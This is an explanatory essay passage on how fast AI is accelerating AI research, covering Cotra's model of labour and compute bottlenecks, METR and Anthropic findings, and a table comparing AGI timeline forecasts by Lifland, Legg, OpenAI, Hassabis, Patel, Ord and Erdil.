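*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes more than doubling the pace at which researchers improve methods. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the methods. Suppose each normally contributes half of yearly progress, and computing power keeps growing as before. For total progress to rise from 1 to 2, the contribution of better methods must rise from 0.5 to 1.5, so researchers must improve methods three times as fast.

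Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments does not grow faster, then the speed of progress in methods rises only with the square root of labour. Improving methods three times as fast would take nine times the labour. Cotra considers methods improving two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, which raises her rough estimate to ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff report informally that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold, which is close to her estimate, though people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

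On this account, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles progress. But Cotra does not find that reassuring. If better models speed up researchers further, and those researchers produce still better models sooner, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That outcome depends on whether each improvement in AI adds more to research than the growing difficulty of finding ideas takes away.

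Work that AI does badly can also hold back the rest. A discussion of an analysis by METR researcher Thomas Kwa gives the example of people who spend half their time coding. If a project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant, free coding can at most double their output. OpenAI likewise expects overall research to speed up less than its coding figures suggest, and says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Models have designed useless evaluations for METR, which suggests that this kind of judgement is one of the capacities advancing more slowly.

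There is no sign yet of a limit that would soon stop the acceleration of AI R&D. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no such bottleneck at Anthropic, but also that the company redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders would most need to see that analysis, because forecasts differ most on what could slow the acceleration.

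### Current forecasts

Forecasts now range from next year to the middle of the century, but they do not all concern the same event.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers so good that a company would choose them alone over the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
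| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI", able to do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | Goal of March 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as well as a person | Median of 2032 |
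| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median of 2038 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median of 2045 |

Legg, another founder of Google DeepMind, gave his estimate in November, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports Hassabis's estimate. The last three estimates in the table come from Forethought and all date from before METR's assessment. Ord, a philosopher, wrote the article himself.

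OpenAI's date is a target rather than a prediction, and its terms are less demanding than they sound. In September 2026 the company said it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet in October its agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them. Both can be true because a system that sometimes finishes a task of a few days may still fail at many shorter ones.

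The forecasts differ partly because they define their targets differently. An automated AI researcher doesn't need every human capacity, so OpenAI could meet its goal in 2028 and Patel's median of 2032 could still be right. A system could also reach Legg's standard by matching typical people and remain far behind the top experts in Lifland and colleagues' definition.

Other disagreements are real. Ord gave transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, and he would surely count AI that beats top experts at virtually everything as transformative. Lifland and colleagues had seen METR's findings, and they expect automated research to close the remaining gaps quickly. Most of their methods give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but several rely on the same recent figures from Anthropic, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. One method extends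 the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. If that skill stops improving, the method would give a later date, however good the models become at writing code.

Ord argues that nobody should hold a narrow view in either direction. His own 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters of early AGI, once gave a distribution that peaked in 2028 but put only a 27% chance on AI matching top experts by then and a 10% chance on it taking until after 2050. He has since moved to earlier dates. Ord's argument relies partly on treating informed people who disagree as equally likely to be right, and Todd's scoring is a reason to give somewhat less weight to those who expect slower progress. But Todd scored predictions about tests, revenue and the use of AI, and success at those is only weak evidence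 that someone can predict when the last missing capacity will arrive.
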